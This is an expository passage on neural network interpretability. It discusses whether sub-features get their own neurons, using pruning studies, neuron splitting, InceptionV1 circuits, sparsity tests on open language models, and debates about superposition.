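A neuron can be redundant without being prunable, and vice versa. Suppose two identical neurons have an activation of 1 for closed 4s, and their weights to the output for 4 are 10 and −9. Together they add 1 to the score. A single neuron with a weight of 1 would do the same, so one of the two is redundant. But neither is prunable, because removing one would change the amount added from 1 to either −9 or 10. A neuron that responds to closed 4s in a way no combination of other neurons matches isn't redundant, but it's prunable if its outgoing weights are zero.

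Casper and colleagues varied the width of several networks trained on photographs from a quarter to four times the usual width. They also tested small networks on artificial data, but not on MNIST. To measure prunability, they removed neurons at random until 20 per cent of the network's answers had changed. To measure redundancy, they counted how many directions were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations, and treated any neurons beyond that number as redundant.

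In most of the experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of both kinds of neuron, but the two numbers didn't always rise together. In one network trained on photographs, changing only the size of the random starting weights changed the ratio between them. Among networks that had to memorise random labels, wider ones also developed more of these neurons, so having many of them isn't evidence that a network has found a simple rule.

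The number of necessary neurons also increased, though more slowly than the number of removable ones. For example, if a layer of 100 neurons has 20 removable ones and a layer of 200 has 50, the number of removable neurons grows 2.5-fold, while the number of necessary ones rises from 80 to 150. The MNIST results show the same pattern, with the share of necessary weights falling as width increased while their number rose.

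Both thresholds could hide a sub-feature. A network could get every closed 4 wrong well before 20 per cent of its answers changed. A neuron that is active only for a rare style adds little to a layer's total variation, so it could fall within the 5 per cent that the redundancy measure ignores, even if no other neuron carries the same information.

Casper and colleagues also generated pictures of what neurons detect in narrow and wide networks. They scored each picture by how smoothly its brightness changed from pixel to pixel, as a rough measure of how interpretable it was. The scores differed between the networks, but neither width scored consistently better across the layers. Gilboa and Gur-Ari had found clearer pictures in their narrow digit network, but their result may not hold for other networks or other ways of judging the pictures.

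### Why pruning can't reveal the code

Even if most of a network can be removed, we can't infer what the remaining neurons respond to, or that each is dedicated to one feature. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons. Six of them use the dense code for four digit styles from the first section, and the other 94 have outgoing weights of zero. A researcher could prune those 94 without any effect, and the remaining code would be as distributed as before.

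A distributed code may even withstand pruning because it is distributed. Suppose that for an image of a closed 4, each of 1,000 neurons adds 0.01 to the difference between the scores for 4 and 9, so that 4 leads by 10. Removing any half of the neurons reduces the lead to 5, and the network still classifies the image as a 4. In a layer with exactly one neuron for each of fifty styles, removing any neuron would affect a style. Pruning would therefore make the distributed layer look half unused, although all its neurons contribute, and the local layer look fully used.

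Retraining after pruning can also change how the network represents its inputs, so even if a researcher found a closed-4 neuron in a winning ticket, the original network might not have had one.

### The same weights over more neurons

Frankle and Carbin found that, for the same number of remaining weights, networks that started out wider were more accurate. They suggest that training may have found better tickets in the wider networks, or that the larger number of neurons may allow arrangements of connections that a narrower network can't have. Golubeva and colleagues found that width matters more than the number of weights, which also suggests that the extra neurons help.

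Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, directly tested the effect of adding neurons. They trained a small network for 25 passes through the data, then split every hidden neuron into several. Each new neuron received a separate part of the original's incoming weights and a copy of its outgoing weights. Because the copies increased the number of weights, they removed the smallest ones until the network had as many weights as before. They then trained both this network and an unsplit one for another 25 passes.

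Splitting a neuron's inputs between the upper and lower halves of the image is meant to reduce interference. If one neuron responds both to the closed top of a 4 and to the loop at the lower left of a 2, the split could give each feature its own neuron without adding weights.

The first experiment used a logical task with known features. The input had 32 on-off values in eight groups of four, and the network had to answer "true" if all four values in any group were on. In one demonstration with much longer training, a network with eight neurons was 78.7 per cent accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent when the split kept each group together, and to 88.7 per cent when the split was random.

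To explain why a random split can help, Kong and colleagues counted collisions, where one neuron receives all the inputs of two different features. If each feature has k inputs and each neuron is split into α parts, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about

α^(2k−1)

For two parts and four inputs, that is 2⁷, or 128. But for each feature, at least one neuron should still receive all its inputs. By their formula, a random network needs more than α^(k−1) × ln(C/ε) neurons before the split, where C is the number of features and ε is the acceptable risk of missing one. With eight features and a risk of 5 per cent, this comes to 41 neurons. The demonstration had only eight, so the formula doesn't guarantee the improvement they observed.

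They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, but did not test MNIST digits. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Hidden neurons before the split | Unsplit network | After a random split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 83.8% |
| 6 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |

The gain fell from 16 points with three neurons to about one point with ten. Layers of 300 neurons, which are common in digit networks, would probably gain much less on a task of this difficulty. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse when the new neurons could share inputs, so the number of neurons was not the only cause of the gain.

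The results are weaker evidence that each new neuron takes on a feature of its own. In the logical task, the weights of the split networks showed clearer patterns for each group of inputs. For the pictures of clothing, Kong and colleagues had to guess from the trained network's weights which pixels belonged together, and splits based on these guesses did no better than random ones. More neurons made the network more accurate on these pictures, but the researchers didn't check whether any of them had learned to detect a feature such as a sleeve or a collar.

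## Do larger networks give sub-features their own neurons?

Some of the clearest examples of sub-features with their own neurons come from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a photograph classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. About a hundred of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. The labels give the breed but not which way the dog's head is facing, so head direction is a sub-feature in the same sense as the closed top of a 4.

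### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how InceptionV1 detects dog heads by studying its neurons and the weights between them. They found separate neurons for heads that face left and heads that face right. These neurons form two mirrored pathways through three layers, and at each step the neurons in one pathway suppress those in the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. They call this pattern "unioning over cases".

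A simplified version shows what the suppression does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

either = L + R

For a clear left-facing head, with l = 1 and r = 0, both L and the final sum are 1. For a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that gives equal evidence for both directions, with l = 1 and r = 1, both are 0. A neuron that just added l and r would be twice as active for the jumble as for a real head.

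A digit network with the same arrangement would have one neuron for open 4s, one for closed 4s, and a third that is active for both. Olah and his colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement, because the network could have detected dog parts in any order. But the direction of the head is useful even though the labels don't include it. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head joined to a neck and respond only when the head is on the correct side.

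This is only one circuit, and the researchers selected it because it was striking. They also found more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, and they had not yet tested their account by editing the weights. The circuit is therefore good evidence that the neurons respond to one direction, but weaker evidence that the network depends on them.

InceptionV1 also has what Olah and colleagues call families, which are sets of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. In one family, each neuron detects a curve at a different angle, and together the neurons cover all 360 degrees. As the researchers rotated an image of a curve, the activation of one neuron gradually fell and that of its neighbour rose. A curve at an in-between angle therefore activates two neighbours, which resembles the coarse code in the first section. The slant of a 4 also varies continuously,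 so a network might represent it with a similar family, while two distinct styles of 4 could have a neuron each.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The same network contains the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. It responds to cats' faces and legs and to the fronts of cars. When the researchers synthesised an image to activate it, the image contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron didn't seem to detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars.

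Such neurons make a network much harder to understand. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues thought they had found how polysemantic neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. They found no such neuron in the next layer, where the car neuron connected to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They explained this as superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so the network could store cars as a combination of dog neurons, save a neuron, and still tell the two apart later.

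If that were typical, larger networks would give little support to the idea that each sub-feature gets its own neuron. A network would have separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, then use dog neurons to store cars as well.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the car circuit, now thinks the people who found it misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car. This is a serious objection, because if the network had stored the feature for later use, something should use it. He attributes the circuit's connections to ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He calls his essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

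### One neuron for cars, or many

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes of a kind that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. Hardly any neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100 per cent are in the new version. Since the number of neurons didn't change, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret.

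He then trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron that covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons for specific kinds. The smaller networks used coarser categories rather than packing unrelated things into the same neuron.

If this holds generally, whether sub-features get their own neurons depends on the network's size. A small network would have one neuron for 4s, and a large one would have a neuron for open 4s and another for closed 4s. But the photograph labels already distinguish several kinds of car, such as convertibles and minivans, so some of Cammarata's specific car neurons may correspond to classes the network was trained to recognize. The direction of a dog's head is more like a handwriting style, because neither has its own label.

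Whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" also depends on who is judging and what they look at. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions produced sets of images as coherent as those for single neurons, so a high share of coherent neurons is more convincing when compared with the share of coherent rotated directions in the same layer. Gale and colleagues found that supposed object detectors in GoogLeNet missed many members of their category and responded to many other things. A neuron may have a clear main meaning and still be an unreliable detector in these ways.

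*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet. It compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Neurons did worse on two measures of how fully an explanation reflects the network's function, and in a study with human users. AlexNet is an older design without the changes that Cammarata made to InceptionV1, so both results could be correct.

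### Why did wider digit networks look less interpretable?

Gilboa and Gur-Ari found in 2019 that single neurons became harder to interpret as the last hidden layer of their digit network grew from 20 to 2,048 neurons. Cammarata's photograph networks stayed interpretable as they grew, and their neurons became more specific. Several explanations could reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested them.

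The number of neurons may matter less than how many distinctions are useful for the task. A photograph classifier with 1,000 categories can use extra neurons to tell one breed or vehicle from another. A digit classifier has ten categories and was already 99.0 per cent accurate with 20 neurons in that layer, so giving the other 2,028 specific roles would have done little to improve its accuracy. In the experiments with artificial classes, the number of local neurons rose with width up to a point and then fell.

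The wide digit layer may also have been hard to read because of its position. Gilboa and Gur-Ari widened only the last hidden layer, and researchers also found the last layer of the original InceptionV1 the hardest to interpret. If the problem was how late layers learn, a different design might have made the wide digit layer readable as well.

Or the method may be responsible, since Gilboa and Gur-Ari's way of drawing single neurons may work less well for those in a wide layer. Cammarata thinks weak tools also made InceptionV1's late layers look more muddled than they were.

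### Neurons with two poles

Language models are much larger than any of these networks. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Hidden neurons of the kind this report is about are in the MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). In many recent models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and multiplies them after passing the first through a nonlinear function:

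a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The first factor acts as a gate. SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and close to its input when the input is strongly positive. With g · x = 3 and u · x = −2, the activation a is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, a is about 0.3. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of outgoing weights.

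An activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two directions poles, and they can have different meanings. He estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

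That is a weaker claim than saying that 90 per cent of neurons stand for one thing, because a neuron that stands for one thing at each pole stands for two things. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to things such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. Whether these count as one thing or several depends on the definition, and Cammarata says the number is only a rough guide.

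Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in its small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and definitions have changed since then, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much the neurons have changed.

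### How one meaning grows into another

Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning, extends it to something closely related, then extends that in turn. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to someone who saw only the final neuron.

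Something similar could happen with digits. A neuron might first detect the loop of a 9, then start responding to the closed top of a 4 because the two look alike, and then to other features of 4s. By the end of training it would respond to straight-topped 4s and to 9s, and a researcher couldn't tell why from its weights or from the images that activate it most strongly.

Superposition works best when the features sharing a neuron don't occur together, whatever their meaning, while recursive generalization predicts that they form a chain of related steps. A weakness of recursive generalization is that people can connect almost any two things given enough steps. Watching neurons during training partly guards against this, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has seen this wherever he has looked, including among the least readable neurons he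 could find in the original InceptionV1 design. A stricter test would be to predict which meaning a neuron will add next.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Neurons can also be judged by how few are needed to account for what a model does. Many researchers had turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a large set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those a sparse autoencoder provides. They used this to trace which neurons cause a model's outputs without a second network. Sparsity doesn't imply that representations are local, because a small set of neurons can produce an answer together even if none of them represents it alone.

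*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how much of the activity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is necessary. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers consist of many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

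The result suggests that the code is sparse in the sense of the first section, with each token strongly activating a small share of the neurons and the weak activations doing little. It doesn't mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are unnecessary, because a neuron that the researchers silenced on one token could be among the strongest on the next. But 320 neurons are still far more than one, so the network represents each token as a pattern over many neurons.

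As with the bed neuron, the average could hide damage to rare cases. If all tokens started with the same loss, quadrupling the loss on one token in a hundred would raise the average by only 3 per cent.

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the cases into modes, one for each role the neuron plays in the network. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

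They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. In a third test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

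The first of these tests is fairly easy because a description could separate passages about Colorado from random text without capturing anything finer, just as a closed 4 is easier to tell from a random digit than from an open 4. The replacement test is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. All these results come from one open model. In a reply, testingthewaters (2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods would work on models whose designs are secret.

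### Larger models use more neurons per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the test measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the results for dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

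| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3, it dropped from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. In the pruned digit networks, the share of necessary weights also fell with size, while their number rose.

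As with the digit networks, the increase could come from more specialised neurons or from the same features being spread over more neurons. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and each layer needs some active neurons.

The fixed limit of 2.9 per cent may also be stricter for larger models. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0, the limits are 0.087 and 0.058. Some of the extra neurons may be needed only to meet the stricter limit.

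inneratom-ai also questions how sparse Goodfire's model really is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, because it is active for every token. If its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to stay within the limit.

A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are, which is a more basic problem. If a neuron responds to any closed loop but the router sends it only 4s, it will look like a detector for closed 4s, because it never receives the 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s that would also activate it. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering procedure sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the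 model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

The sorting may itself represent sub-features. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts specialise in quite narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system. In the 1990s, Hinton, Revow and Dayan used a similar arrangement for handwriting, with a separate group of units for each style. In a network like this, a sub-feature can have its own group of neurons rather than a single neuron.

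### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these studies start with the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which can give a different picture. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron adds "John" both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. Judged only by the inputs that activate it, this neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated topics.

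An automated description of this neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. So a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have a single effect on the output. In a digit network, a neuron that responded to both closed 4s and crossed 7s might seem to mix two styles, but it could have a single effect if both styles are evidence against the digit 1.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron can have two unrelated meanings and still contribute only one at a time. For example, if w means "John" and −w means something unrelated, a neuron can add w in one context and −w in another, but it can't add both for the same token. The 1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the view that some neurons have several roles, and it isn't an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic.

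The same researchers tried a version of the reading test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine information from many neurons, so these results suggest that the selected neurons held a useful part of the information but not all of it.

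### A readable neuron doesn't hold a whole fact

The John neuron is easy to interpret, but it doesn't store the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. It also helps produce the name of the password-cracking program, and other neurons have to detect the subject of the question. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

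Whether a neuron has a clear meaning is therefore a separate question from whether a fact is stored in one neuron, and the answers can differ for the same model. Similarly, a digit network could represent a closed 4 using neurons with clear meanings, such as a loop, a long stem and a gap at the lower left, without any of them being specific to closed 4s.

A network can also store facts in neurons that have no clear meaning. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how to build a fact-storing MLP without any training. A fact is a pair of vectors, a key such as "France" and a value such as "Paris". The MLP stores it if its output for the key matches the correct value better than any other:

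MLP(kᵢ) · v_correct > MLP(kᵢ) · v_other

Garcia and colleagues choose the weights into the hidden neurons at random, so they don't assign any of those neurons to France. The outgoing weights store the facts. Under the standard Hebbian rule, each outgoing weight is found by multiplying the neuron's activation for each stored key by the corresponding number in that key's value, then adding up the products. Given the key "France", every active neuron contributes a little of "Paris" and a little of the other values. The contributions to "Paris" add up, while the others largely cancel if different keys produce sufficiently different activation patterns.

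This method stores F facts in a number of weights that grows as F log F, which is the best possible rate. For a million facts, log F is about 20, so each fact takes on the order of 20 weights, ignoring constant factors. A local design would use far more weights, because it needs one neuron for each fact. In a model with 1,000 numbers in its residual stream, a gated neuron has about 3,000 weights, 1,000 each for g, u and w.

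But a construction shows only what is possible. Trained models also store facts at close to the best rate, according to earlier work that Garcia and colleagues cite, yet Shone and Dunlap found readable neurons involved in recalling those facts. Efficient storage doesn't seem to require unreadable neurons. One reason may be that neurons can represent facts in combination. A thousand neurons form about 166 million combinations of three, so a model could store many more facts than it has neurons even if each neuron had one plain meaning.

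### Neurons and the residual stream

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), however, start from the premise in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context. Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron's role depends on context, so the two groups disagree mostly about how many roles a typical neuron has and how closely related those roles are.

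Turner and colleagues focus mainly on a problem that would remain even if every feature were readable. Features in different layers affect each other through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions overlap. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and an unrelated feature in a later layer reads along (0.3, 0.95). The effective weight between them is 0.3, even though the connection is not useful to the model. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for weights like this, which are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

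A large weight between a closed-top neuron and the output for 2 has no effect on real digits if closed tops and 2s never occur together, but someone who saw the weight might conclude that closed tops are evidence for a 2. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many weights between pairs of features that were never active together across millions of tokens. To study the problem in a simpler setting, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model and scored its weights by how much they affected the output and whether they helped. Interference makes it harder to tell how neurons work together, but it doesn't by itself make each neuron's meaning less clear.

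Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places superposition in the residual stream and not in the neurons. She gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it is worth.
4. VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into subcomponents, found fewer working subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

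The first three are arguments about what would be efficient, and training doesn't always find the most efficient solution. The fourth is evidence from a trained model, though it depends on the method finding all the subcomponents. Her view also fits the special role that the nonlinear function gives single neurons. The residual stream adds up contributions from every layer without applying such a function to the sum, so there is much less reason to expect features to line up with its individual numbers.

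Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere. A digit network with thousands of hidden neurons may well have spare capacity, but that doesn't guarantee one neuron per feature. The network that Adler and colleagues trained had 16 hidden neurons for eight pairs of inputs, and it still spread each pair over several neurons.
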